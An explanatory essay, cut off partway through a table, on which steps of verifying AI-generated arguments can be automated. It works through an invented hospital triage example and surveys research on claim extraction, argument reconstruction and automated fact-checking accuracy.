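# Verifying AI-generated arguments: which steps can be automated and which need human judgement

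## What checking an argument involves, and what it means to automate a step

An argument consists of a conclusion, the premises offered to support it, and the inferences that connect them. AI systems now routinely produce arguments, for example when they recommend a purchase, a treatment or a change of policy and give reasons. Someone then has to verify the argument to decide whether to accept its conclusion, often in less time than the subject needs and sometimes without knowing the subject well. Programs can already do some of this verification, but other parts have no fixed procedure for a program or a person to follow, and it is not always obvious which parts those are.

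The example below is invented. An AI system writes a report for a hospital about a triage tool, which is software that sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care. The report contains this argument:

1. In a trial, the tool cut missed emergencies from 8% to 5%.
2. The hospital sees 10,000 patients a year.
3. So the tool will prevent 300 missed emergencies a year.
4. This benefit outweighs the extra false alarms.
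5. So the hospital should adopt the tool.

### The parts of an argument

Claims 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the argument gives no support for them. Claim 5 is the conclusion. Claim 3 is both a conclusion from claims 1 and 2 and a premise for claim 5. The inferences are the moves between claims, which the word "so" marks here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, an article on the study of everyday reasoning, gives the same three parts in a definition from the philosopher David Hitchcock. According to the article, a good argument needs premises that are true, or at least acceptable, and a conclusion that follows from them.

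An argument can meet either requirement without the other. Logicians call a deductive argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. An invalid argument can also have true premises and a true conclusion. For example, all popes live at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. Each of those statements was true in his lifetime, but an argument of the same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, such as that the Earth is a basketball because all basketballs are round and the Earth is round. A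 checker who finds a flaw in an argument has therefore not refuted its conclusion, and the hospital might do well to adopt the tool even if the report's case for it is bad.

Few practical arguments are meant to be valid. The University of Minnesota's *Part Five*, a textbook chapter on logic, distinguishes deductive arguments, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises are supposed only to make it probable. An inductive argument is strong if its premises would, if true, make the conclusion probable. Strength comes in degrees, and a new fact can reduce it even when every premise remains true. For example, if it turns out that the trial took place in a children's hospital and the buyer treats mostly elderly patients, claim 1 is still true but supports claim 3 much less.

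The step to claim 3 combines deduction, in taking three percentage points of 10,000, with induction, in predicting that this hospital will see the same improvement as the trial. A checker can make the whole step valid by adding the premise "the tool will work as well here as it did in the trial", but the doubt about the prediction then applies to that premise, and someone still has to address it.

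### The steps of a check

A full check has five steps, in roughly this order:

1. *Reconstruct the argument.* The checker sets out the claims, including those the author left unstated, and shows which claims support which.
2. *Test the premises.* Does the trial exist, and does its report give those figures?
3. *Test the inferences.* Supposing the premises true, do they establish the next claim or make it probable?
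4. *Test for consistency.* A report that puts the hospital at 10,000 patients on one page and 7,000 on another has gone wrong somewhere, even if nobody yet knows where.
5. *Weigh the whole.* The checker decides whether everything that survived is enough to accept the conclusion.

In all five, the checker also has to choose which claims to check. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, and the checker may have only an afternoon, so checking the hospital's patient numbers leaves less time for checking the trial.

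In *Developing a Procedure for Argument-Checking*, Plug and Wagemans (2025), two argumentation theorists at the University of Amsterdam, try to set out how people can check an argument. They start from a weakness of ordinary fact-checking. When the Dutch politician Thierry Baudet denied that the Netherlands had had excess deaths in 2020, fact-checkers used official statistics to show that he was wrong. But he had used the denial to support a larger accusation, that the government and the media were misleading the public with false figures, and the fact-checkers did not examine the link between the denial and the accusation.

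In Plug and Wagemans's own procedure, the evaluator first maps the argument by finding the main claim and what supports it. The evaluator then identifies the type of each argument, meaning how the premise is supposed to support the conclusion, and uses that type to derive a set of critical questions. Plug and Wagemans apply this procedure to the slogans on the campaign bus from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. One argument on their map has the premise that leaving would free £350 million a week for the National Health Service and the conclusion "Vote leave". They classify it as a pragmatic argument, one that recommends an action for its results, and ask whether leaving would really free that sum (acceptability), whether freeing it is a relevant reason to leave (relevance), and whether it is enough of a reason (sufficiency).

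The written procedure stops there and leaves the answers to the evaluator. Plug and Wagemans call it "quasi-algorithmic" and expect software to help with tasks such as identifying argument types and suggesting critical questions. A newspaper fact-check had corrected the bus's figure to £248 million, which bears on acceptability but not on relevance or sufficiency. The paper gives only this one worked example and does not test whether two evaluators who followed the stages would reach the same verdict. It is therefore evidence that people can systematise the questions, but it leaves open how far they can systematise the answers. The three criteria come from a textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. Some thirty years later, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair defends a place for all three, though in "much-modified roles".

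### Exact checks, statistical checks and judgement

Automating a step means having a program carry it out without a person deciding each case. How reliable the result is depends on the kind of step.

In an exact check, a stated rule and the input determine the correct output. Arithmetic is the simplest case, and nobody needs to estimate how often a calculator agrees with experts about multiplication. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) groups calculators with proof assistants such as Lean, which check whether each line of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier lines by permitted rules.

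In a statistical check, a model carries out the step and people can measure its error rate against agreed answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a language model to grade other models' answers to factual questions and gave the grader the correct answers. A human annotator then labelled 50 answers per model for each type of question, and agreed with the grader between 98% and 100% of the time, depending on the type. That is a good result, but having the correct answers made the grader's task easier, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to a model that grades medical arguments.

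A judgement is a choice for which no agreed procedure or answer key exists beforehand, whether a person or a machine makes it. A language model that rates an argument "convincing, 8 out of 10" has made a judgement, because there is nothing to score its rating against. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 judge models gave overall scores to single responses without a reference answer, the scores bunched near the top of the scale and changed with the random seed, the number that sets the chance element in a model's output. This inconsistency can be detected without an answer key, because the same judge gives the same text different scores. Consistent scores would not show that a judge is accurate, however, since it could make the same error every time.

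An error rate can mislead when a question that calls for judgement is scored against an answer key. The usual way to validate a model judge is to have several people rate each item, merge their ratings into one "gold label", and count how often the model matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that for many items more than one rating is reasonable, because the item is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. Making each rater pick a single option hides this. They had five commercial models rate text for toxicity, and the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. Percentage agreement is therefore informative only for items that have one right answer.

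Whether a step has a written rule and whether a person finds it hard are poor guides to the kind of check it allows. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions the task of deciding whether an image contains a bus. Nobody has a written rule for this that works on real photographs, but people agree on the answer almost every time, so a researcher can collect a thousand labelled pictures and count a model's mistakes. That makes recognising a bus a statistical check. Few people could follow a proof of several hundred pages, but once it is in a formal language, the check is exact. Getting it into that language is a separate step, with errors of its own.

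Preparatory work can also turn a step that needs human judgement into one that can be automated. Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to mark once the marker has the answer key, and that good test cases do the same for code. If senior doctors went through last year's triage records and agreed which patients had been emergencies, the hospital could score a program's sorting of those patients. The doctors would exercise their judgement once, in advance, to produce the key.

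### Performing a step and knowing that it went well

Whether a machine can perform a step is a separate question from whether anyone can tell that it performed the step well, and people often use evidence about one to answer the other.

*"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* describes a writer who found language models useful for feedback on a philosophical essay, and considers whether this shows that models are becoming good at tasks whose success is hard to verify. It tentatively concludes that it does not. A writer's sense that a suggestion is reasonable is a messy criterion, and it is impressive that a model can satisfy it, but success is easy to observe because the writer either likes the suggestion or does not. The feedback was meant to give readers more sensible views on the topic, and nobody in the exchange observes whether it does. The writer's approval and the effect on readers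 probably go together to some degree, but it is unknown how closely, and the advice would look equally impressive even if the connection were weak.

*LLM verification* (2025) makes a related distinction between properties whose truth depends on human judgement and properties whose truth depends on the world. A panel of readers could settle whether the triage report reads well in a few hours, because that is a matter of human judgement. Whether the tool will prevent 300 missed emergencies depends on what happens in the world, so the hospital would learn the answer only after a year of use, and only if it had some way of counting the emergencies it missed.

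Checking an answer can also take much less time than producing it, or much more. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, while Wei's example of a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and would take years to test. These differences have no bearing on whether a machine could produce a good sudoku solution or a good diet.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and those that are hard to supervise

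Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks, which they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for a good result, so someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Bowkis and colleagues also class spotting the bus as fuzzy, so the term covers both tasks where people cannot state the rule and tasks where they do not agree on the answer.

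Bowkis and colleagues therefore add a further category, the hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are scattered, but if they all err in the same direction, ten reviewers reach the same wrong answer as one, with more confidence. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They could correct the error because someone could run a test. The paper's larger concern is that automated research on AI safety will contain errors nobody catches, and in that field the decisive test may be too dangerous to run.

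These terms overlap with the three kinds of step but don't match them exactly. Tasks that allow an exact check are crisp. The bus example is fuzzy but still allows a statistical check. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks need judgement, and they are the worst case because an answer key built from human answers would contain the errors it was supposed to catch. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on testing AI systems with realistic software tasks, uses "fuzzy" more loosely to mean hard to evaluate. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify, comparing this to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

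A task can also look crisp without being crisp. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which a program attacks an AI system to find its faults. Someone or something must still choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous response, even though the task seems to have a clear result.

### The triage argument, step by step

| Part of the argument | What the checker has to settle | Kind of step |
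|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Does the trial exist, and does its report give 8% and 5%? | Looks procedural: exact for matching the figures, statistical if a model reads the trial report |
| Claim 2 | Do the hospital's records show 10,000 patients a year? | Looks procedural: exact, given the records |
| Claim 3, the sum | Is 3% of 10,000 equal to 300? | Exact |
| Claim 3, the forecast | Are the trial's patients enough like this hospital's? | Judgement |
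| Claim 4 | Does the benefit outweigh the extra false alarms? | Judgement |
| Claim 5 | Does anything missing from the report, such as the price or a rival tool, change the answer? | Judgement |

The steps in the procedural rows can also depend on judgement. A calculator can confirm that 3% of 10,000 is 300, but that sum fits the argument only if the trial's percentages are shares of all patients. If they are shares of the patients who really were emergencies, and the hospital sees 1,000 of those a year, the tool would prevent 30 missed emergencies, not 300. Somebody has to check what the 8% is a percentage of, because the calculator can't detect that the wrong total was used.

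Claim 4 has the opposite problem. A program has almost nothing to compute, because the report doesn't give the number of extra false alarms. If there were 3,000 a year, a program could instantly calculate that the hospital would be accepting ten false alarms for each of the 300 emergencies it caught. Whether ten is too many depends on how much staff time a false alarm takes at this hospital, how much it delays other patients, and how much weight the hospital should give to avoiding a missed emergency. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on real business tasks, suggests how a model might handle such a question on its own. Agents that ranked job applicants did better on countable requirements, such as years of experience, than on "strong leadership potential". When the instructions listed several criteria without weights, the same agent put technical depth first for one candidate and breadth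 of experience first for the next.

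## Extracting the claims and reconstructing the argument

The triage argument came as a numbered list of five claims. A real report from an AI system would more likely be several pages of prose, with those claims scattered among background, hedges and repetition. Before anyone can test the claims, two steps are needed. Claim extraction turns the text into a list of separate statements that a checker can examine one at a time. Argument reconstruction then links those statements and adds the unstated premises. Language models now extract claims fairly well. They can also reconstruct arguments plausibly, but two plausible reconstructions of the same argument can differ enough that it succeeds in one and fails in the other.

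### From prose to a list of claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a system from Microsoft Research that prepares a model's answers for fact-checking. It works in four steps:

1. *Split the text.* Claimify cuts the answer into sentences and attaches some of the surrounding text to each one as context.
2. *Drop what nobody can check.* A language model decides whether each sentence contains anything verifiable. If a sentence mixes fact with opinion, the model rewrites it to keep only the fact.
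3. *Resolve the references.* "They will update the policy next year" leaves open who, which policy and which year. The model fills these in if a group of readers would probably agree on the answer from the context. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence.
4. *Write self-contained statements.* The model breaks what remains into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred words in brackets, so that a reader can see what the author did not write.

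Earlier systems had some of these steps. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits model-written biographies into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and reports the percentage that a source such as Wikipedia supports. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's extraction method does not work outside biographies. SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other subjects, with one step that replaces vague references and another that removes irrelevant claims. According to the VeriScore paper (2024), the relevance step also removes many claims that a fact-checker could verify. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences as context, so it doesn't need a separate step to replace vague references.

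A good extractor would turn the triage argument into something like this:

- In the trial that the report cites, the triage tool cut missed emergencies from 8% to 5% (of a total the report does not specify).
- The hospital sees 10,000 patients a year.
- The tool will prevent 300 missed emergencies a year at this hospital.
- Preventing 300 missed emergencies a year outweighs the extra false alarms.
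- The hospital should adopt the tool.

An extractor built for fact-checking might well produce a shorter list. The last two claims are a value judgement and a recommendation, so a filter for verifiable content would probably remove them, and the argument would lose its conclusion. The first claim could be lost too, because Claimify's third step would discard the sentence about the trial if readers could not agree on what the 8% is a percentage of. Everything else in the argument depends on that sentence. Discarding an ambiguous sentence makes sense for a fact-checker, who would otherwise risk testing a claim the author never made, but someone checking an argument needs to keep it and flag the ambiguity.

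### How good the extractors are

Metropolitansky and Larson judge an extractor on three criteria. *Entailment* means that if the source text is true, the extracted claim must be true. *Coverage* means that the extracted claims include everything verifiable in the text and nothing unverifiable. *Decontextualisation* means that each claim keeps its meaning when it stands alone.

The third is the hardest to score, because people disagree about how much context is enough. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles mentions "John Smith's support for government regulations", and the extractor writes "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim seems complete, but a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulating health care might mark it false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore have a model write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, then search for evidence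 on both versions. They count a failure if the verdicts differ, or if evidence for the short version does not support the full one.

They tested four extractors on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. DnD, the one not yet introduced, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details that the claims cover | Covered details that are verifiable |
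|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% |

VeriScore has the best figure in the first column but missed 44% of the verifiable details, so a high figure there does not show that extraction is solved. False statements left off the list are never checked. The four methods performed similarly on decontextualisation, with roughly 78% to 81% of claims passing.

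Claimify's own developers produced these results on one dataset, using GPT-4o as both extractor and grader. They checked the grader by hand and disagreed with it on only 5 of 80 entailment labels. The coverage test also needed people to mark which sentences contained a factual claim. Agreement among the three annotators rose from 0.44 to 0.72 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) after two practice rounds in which they discussed their differences. The labels used to test coverage therefore partly reflect a convention the annotators agreed on among themselves.

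The newest evaluations show a similar trade-off between accuracy and completeness. *Peerify* (2026) ran several extractors on peer reviews. One, Fenice, produced 739 claims, with a precision of 0.872 (the share of its claims that matched the reference list) and a recall of 0.538 (the share of the reference list that it found). Google's Gemma had a higher recall, 0.762, but produced 2,464 claims. Another model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the reference list and judged the matches, so these figures measure agreement with that model's reading of the reviews. *EAVer* (2026) instead matches claims to its answer key by how similar their character strings are, which can count a correct paraphrase as a miss.

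Human readers also miss claims. For *FactReview* (2026), three people read each research paper and listed its verifiable claims before seeing an automated system's list. Adjudicators then pooled the human and automated claims, without knowing which were which, and removed the invalid ones. The average reader had found 68.3% of the remaining claims and the system 88.1%. The comparison favours a system that lists many valid claims, because those claims become part of the pool, but the average reader still missed almost a third of the accepted claims.

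### How the size of the units changes the score

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use a two-sentence text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts one claim from each sentence. Their own system, TriQua, separates the core of a claim from its qualifications and counts four units: the location, the population, the date and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, VeriScore rejects the whole second claim and scores the text one out of two, or 50%, whereas TriQua rejects only the date and scores it three out of four, or 75%.

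Both scores are calculated correctly. A wrong year matters a great deal to a reader calculating population growth, but hardly at all to one who wants a rough idea of France's population.

The effect is large on real texts as well. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same model-written biographies, and the FActScores changed with the method. Depending on the method, the original sentences supported an average of 20.0 to 42.3 subclaims per biography. The method that produced the most supported subclaims gave a lower FActScore than most of the others. A percentage of "supported claims" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the extractor splits a text, and two reports are comparable only if the same extractor processed both.

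Always choosing the smallest possible claim does not help, because there is no smallest claim. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim per state but could be split further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". Each such trivial truth raises the percentage of supported claims without making the text more accurate.

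Small units can also lose the context that makes a claim true. RefChecker, which reduces every fact to a subject, a relation and an object, did well on biographies. But on longer answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, the model Qwen3.5 judged that 92.9% of RefChecker's units followed from the text, compared with 98.5% of TriQua's.

Splitting may not always improve the verdict. When Liu and colleagues gave a large version of Qwen3.5 short claims with the relevant evidence, it did best by judging each claim whole. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 86.2, compared with 85.9 after TriQua had split the claims and 83.6 after VeriScore had. When a claim was split, wrongly rejecting one piece meant rejecting the whole claim, even if it was true. *CREDENCE* (2026) found splitting most useful for dense scientific sentences that contain two or three facts. The best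 size for the pieces seems to depend on the text and on what the reader wants to know, so someone has to choose it, but they can choose once and apply the same rule to every report.

### Linking the claims

A list of claims does not show which of them support others. Researchers in argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments in text, train models to find these links. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) describes a pipeline that finds them in risk assessments written by teams of AI agents. One model marks the passages that state a claim or premise. Another labels each pair of passages according to whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither.

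On a standard set of student essays, a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the first task reached an F1 of 0.87 for finding the exact boundaries of each stretch of text. On the second task, which used about 290 short argumentative texts, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.81, averaged over the three labels. A model with about 500 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-4.1's estimated size, reached 0.79. These scores are good enough for drafting a map of an argument.

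The second test was easier than real use in two ways. The model received text already split at the correct boundaries, and only about 40% of the pairs were unrelated. A report with 100 claims has 9,900 ordered pairs, almost all of them unrelated. If the model wrongly linked 5% of the unrelated pairs, it would draw nearly 500 false links. Cakar and Kristensson's pipeline can be restricted to pairs from nearby sections, but it would then miss the link between a figure on page 1 and a conclusion on page 12 that depends on it.

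In the triage argument, the classifier should find that claims 1 and 2 each support claim 3. These separate labels do not record that the two claims support claim 3 only when combined, since the figure of 300 cannot be derived from the trial result or the number of patients alone. The pipeline also links only claims stated in the text, while most practical arguments depend on some unstated ones.

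### Training models to add the missing premises

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GAAR, that automates this part too. A language model looks for fallacies and then writes out the premises and conclusion, including unstated premises. A logic program tests whether the conclusion follows and removes premises that the conclusion does not need. Another model call checks whether the result is faithful to the original, meaning accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the reconstruction fails either test, the first model tries again.

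Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources. Models from the GPT-5 family had written more than half of them. GAAR's reconstructions had about eight premises on average, of which about 41%, or about three per argument, were unstated in the original.

The paper reports that all of GAAR's reconstructions were valid in its test, compared with 59.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model inside GAAR, when it was simply asked to reconstruct the arguments. But validity is easy to achieve, because GAAR repeats the process until the result passes the logic program's check, and anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Faithfulness is the more informative measure, and GAAR's advantage on it was small. Leaving ties aside, GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting, without any special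 system, won 48.8% of its head-to-head comparisons with GAAR. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged these comparisons, and a human expert who reviewed a sample found 89.5% of its decisions correct.

Ryu and colleagues found the same tension when they used the reconstructions as training data. After this training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the standard version. But the judge found the standard version's reconstructions more faithful in 64.0% of comparisons, again excluding ties. The training taught the model to close logical gaps, but apparently made it somewhat less faithful to what the author had meant.

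Learning to reconstruct arguments helped with other tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 62.9 on a test of legal arguments when it learned reconstruction before training for the test, and 54.7 without learning reconstruction first, though the test had only 98 questions. On a larger test of logical reasoning, the gain was about one point.

Results from a small benchmark look worse at first sight. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on moral theory. They gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51.

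Kierans and colleagues then read one model's reasoning and traced much of the shortfall to the format of the answers. Models often listed several conclusions where the answer key had one. They also split claims such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two, and the grader gave no credit for either half. This is another example of the unit-size problem. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most models. Under one fixed set of instructions, the average for five models rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

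Format and framing probably explain a good part of the low scores, but the number of premises is more than a matter of format, because anyone reconstructing a new argument has to work out how many it needs. The models also did about as well, and often better, without the source text, which suggests that they already knew these famous arguments. They could not rely on such knowledge with a hospital's internal report. One model generated the whole answer key, so a different but equally fair reading could be marked as a mistake. The benchmark also has no human scores, so nobody knows how well a careful philosopher would do.

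### Which premise to supply

The last step of the triage argument goes from "this benefit outweighs the extra false alarms" to "the hospital should adopt the tool". It is not valid as it stands. Either of these premises would make it valid:

- *The broad premise:* a hospital should adopt every tool whose benefit outweighs its extra false alarms.
- *The narrow premise:* this hospital should adopt this tool if its benefit outweighs its extra false alarms.

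The broad premise is very hard to defend, because a tool could pass that test and still cost more than the hospital's budget, or a rival tool could catch more emergencies for less money. The narrow premise only has to hold in one case. If the hospital has already set the money aside and no rival tool is on offer, a manager could defend it in two sentences. A checker who supplies the broad premise will therefore reject the argument, while one who supplies the narrow premise may accept it. Neither premise is in the text, so even a perfect claim extractor could not settle which checker is right.

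GAAR faced the same choice in reconstructing an argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. Its first reconstruction was valid and used a general rule covering any two practices that share this property. The judge rejected the rule as broader than the author intended, since it would also apply to abstinence. The second reconstruction, also valid, mentioned only contraception and abortion, and the judge accepted it.

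Ryu and colleagues instructed the judge to read charitably, which means preferring the strongest sensible reading of an unclear passage. They had therefore decided in advance how generously to read all 3,175 arguments. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool benefits from charitable reading, because it would learn little from a weak version of the argument. Charitable reading is less suitable for testing whether the AI system reasons well, because the reader may repair a gap that the system overlooked.

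The narrow premise also nearly repeats the step it is meant to justify. As with the premise added to the forecast in claim 3, adding it only moves the doubt from the step to the premise, and someone still has to ask about the price and the rivals. The checker could ask the AI system which premise the argument relied on, but the system may give a defensible one whether or not the original argument used it.

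## Checking premises against evidence

After listing an argument's premises, including the unstated ones, a checker needs to find out whether they are true. Software can now check many premises about things on record, such as last year's patient numbers, but it does worse when the right source is hard to find. No source could settle some premises, such as a claim that one harm matters more than another.

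### From a claim to a label

Most automated fact-checkers follow the same four steps. The first premise of the triage argument, that the tool cut missed emergencies from 8% to 5% in a trial, can serve as an example.

1. *Form a query.* A language model turns the claim into one or more searches, such as the tool's name with "trial" and "missed emergencies". Some systems first write questions that the evidence should answer, such as who ran the trial.
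2. *Retrieve sources.* A search returns the documents that match best. Here they might be a journal article, the manufacturer's press release and a newspaper story.
3. *Compare the claim with the sources.* A model reads the relevant passages and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. *Assign a label.* The usual labels are "supported", "contradicted" and "insufficient evidence". Some systems add "not assessable", for claims too vague or too subjective for any search to settle.

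The label "insufficient evidence" depends on the search as well as the claim. If the query misses the journal article, a true claim about the trial may get this label, and a better query would change the label. Some newer systems therefore search again whenever the model's confidence in its verdict is low.

### What a source says and what is true

Suppose the search finds only the manufacturer's press release, which gives the figures 8% and 5%. The manufacturer does say that the tool cut missed emergencies by that much, but the claim could still be false. Checking attribution means checking whether a source makes the claim. To conclude that the claim is true, a checker also needs the premise that the source is reliable on this point. A pipeline that labels the claim "supported" has usually assumed that premise without listing it. FActScore's percentage of supported claims also measures attribution.

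Attribution is far easier to automate because everything needed for the answer is in two short texts. Researchers can therefore build an answer key with little effort. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores attribution and truth separately, and its automated judge agreed with human annotators on attribution 93.1% of the time. The test used only 30 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 98%. The annotators agreed with one another 78.2% of the time, which suggests that many cases are unclear even for attribution.

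To check truth, the same study had GPT-4o-mini search the web and rate each claim on a five-point scale. Anyone who wanted to validate those ratings in the same way would first have to fact-check each claim by hand. The difference between attribution and truth matters because a report that cites a source for every sentence can pass every attribution check and still be wrong throughout if its sources are bad.

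### Accuracy on real claims

Much of the recent evidence comes from AVeriTeC, a dataset used in *ClaimCheck* (2025). It contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, each with a verdict and the web evidence for it. In 2025, teams competed to verify 1,000 new claims. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found good enough evidence, which a language model judged by comparing it with the reference evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports the results. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a similar rule for claims that combine an image with text.

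*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models across four datasets: AVeriTeC, scientific claims written by experts (SciFact), climate claims from social media (ClimateCheck) and climate claims linked to Wikipedia passages (ClimateFEVER). *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests a related skill, answering questions about recent news.

| Test | Score | What counts as correct |
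|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, development set | 75.2% (HerO) | The verdict |
| AVeriTeC contest, 2025 | 33% (AIC CTU, the winner) | The verdict, with good enough evidence |
| Image-and-text contest, 2026 | 54.6% (HUMANE, the winner) | The verdict, with good enough evidence |
| SciFact | 70.2% (SANCTUARY, the best tested) | The verdict |
| ClimateCheck | 61.8% (Longformer, the best tested) | The verdict |
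| ClimateFEVER | 45% (AIC CTU, the best tested) | The verdict |
| LiveNewsBench | 60.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, with search) | The answer to a question |

The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap between 75% and 33% on AVeriTeC. The stricter rule can reject a correct verdict if the system found different but equally good evidence. The contest also limited teams to openly available models and one minute per claim. Changing the scoring rule can even reverse the ranking of two systems. EFC beat AIC CTU 0.49 to 0.41 under an older way of scoring the evidence, but lost 0.20 to 0.33 under the new one.

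A system can also score well without checking any evidence. Usmanova and colleagues trained Longformer, a fairly small model, on ClimateCheck's claims and verdicts, and it came first on that dataset without seeing any evidence. It had apparently learned how false climate claims tend to be worded, which would not help it detect a false claim in a soberly written hospital report.

Finding evidence seems to be harder than reading it. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with evidence selected by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On ClimateCheck, language models were less accurate with documents found by a simple search than with no documents. *Exploring Human-AI Synergy for Complex Claim Verification* (Mukherjee, Jonker and Murukannaiah, 2025) studied 150 claims and found that models wrote good questions for investigating them, but that evidence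 gathered automatically led to less accurate verdicts than evidence chosen by experts. Comparisons with human-selected evidence may exaggerate the problem a little, because a person who selects evidence to justify a known verdict has already done part of the model's work.

Search is still much better than memory for recent events. On LiveNewsBench, turning search off lowered models' scores by between 17 and 74.5 percentage points. Political claims are harder. According to *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), DeVerna and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to verify them even with both web search and explicit reasoning, unless someone supplied selected background material.

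The best current systems can probably do better than most of these results. HerO and the general-purpose language models that Usmanova and colleagues tested were all based on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024.

### How much of a text can be checked

All of those tests start from claims that somebody has already chosen as worth checking. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, illustrate how little of an argument may be left after that selection. They asked models to identify who wrote anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and to list the observations that pointed to each name. They then tested the factual claims in the explanations that four models gave for 5,000 reviews.

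The 20,000 explanations contained 107,645 observations. From these, Google's Gemini 4 Argon extracted 8,448 candidate claims about the outside world, or about eight for every 100 observations. Most of the other observations described the review itself or speculated about the reviewer. Argon then used Google Search to check 5,477 of the claims, and labelled them as follows:

| Label | Claims | Share |
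|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5,192 | 94.8% |
| Contradicted | 161 | 2.9% |
| Insufficient evidence | 61 | 1.1% |
| Not assessable | 63 | 1.2% |

Excluding the claims that Argon could not assess, 95.9% were supported, which is the figure the paper emphasises. It deserves some caution because Argon extracted and checked the claims and had written some of the explanations itself, and the paper describes no human check of its labels. The checked claims also came from only 2,000 of the 5,000 reviews, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them. Those reviews may not have been typical, since they had about 2.7 claims each, compared with 1.7 across the whole set.

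Even if every label is right, the result is little help in deciding whether to believe the explanations. Across the full collection of 15,136 reviews, the four models named the right person between 5.4% and 48.8% of the time, so most of their explanations argued for the wrong reviewer, even though nearly all the claims that Argon checked were true.

The figure of eight per 100 is specific to biographies, which consist largely of dates, places and jobs that a checker can look up. In the triage argument, a checker can look up only two of the five claims, the trial result and the number of patients.

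### What a checker can do with each type of premise

How far a search can go depends on what sort of claim the premise makes.

| Type | Example | What software can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | The hospital saw 10,000 patients last year. | Look up the number in the hospital's records. | Are the records right? |
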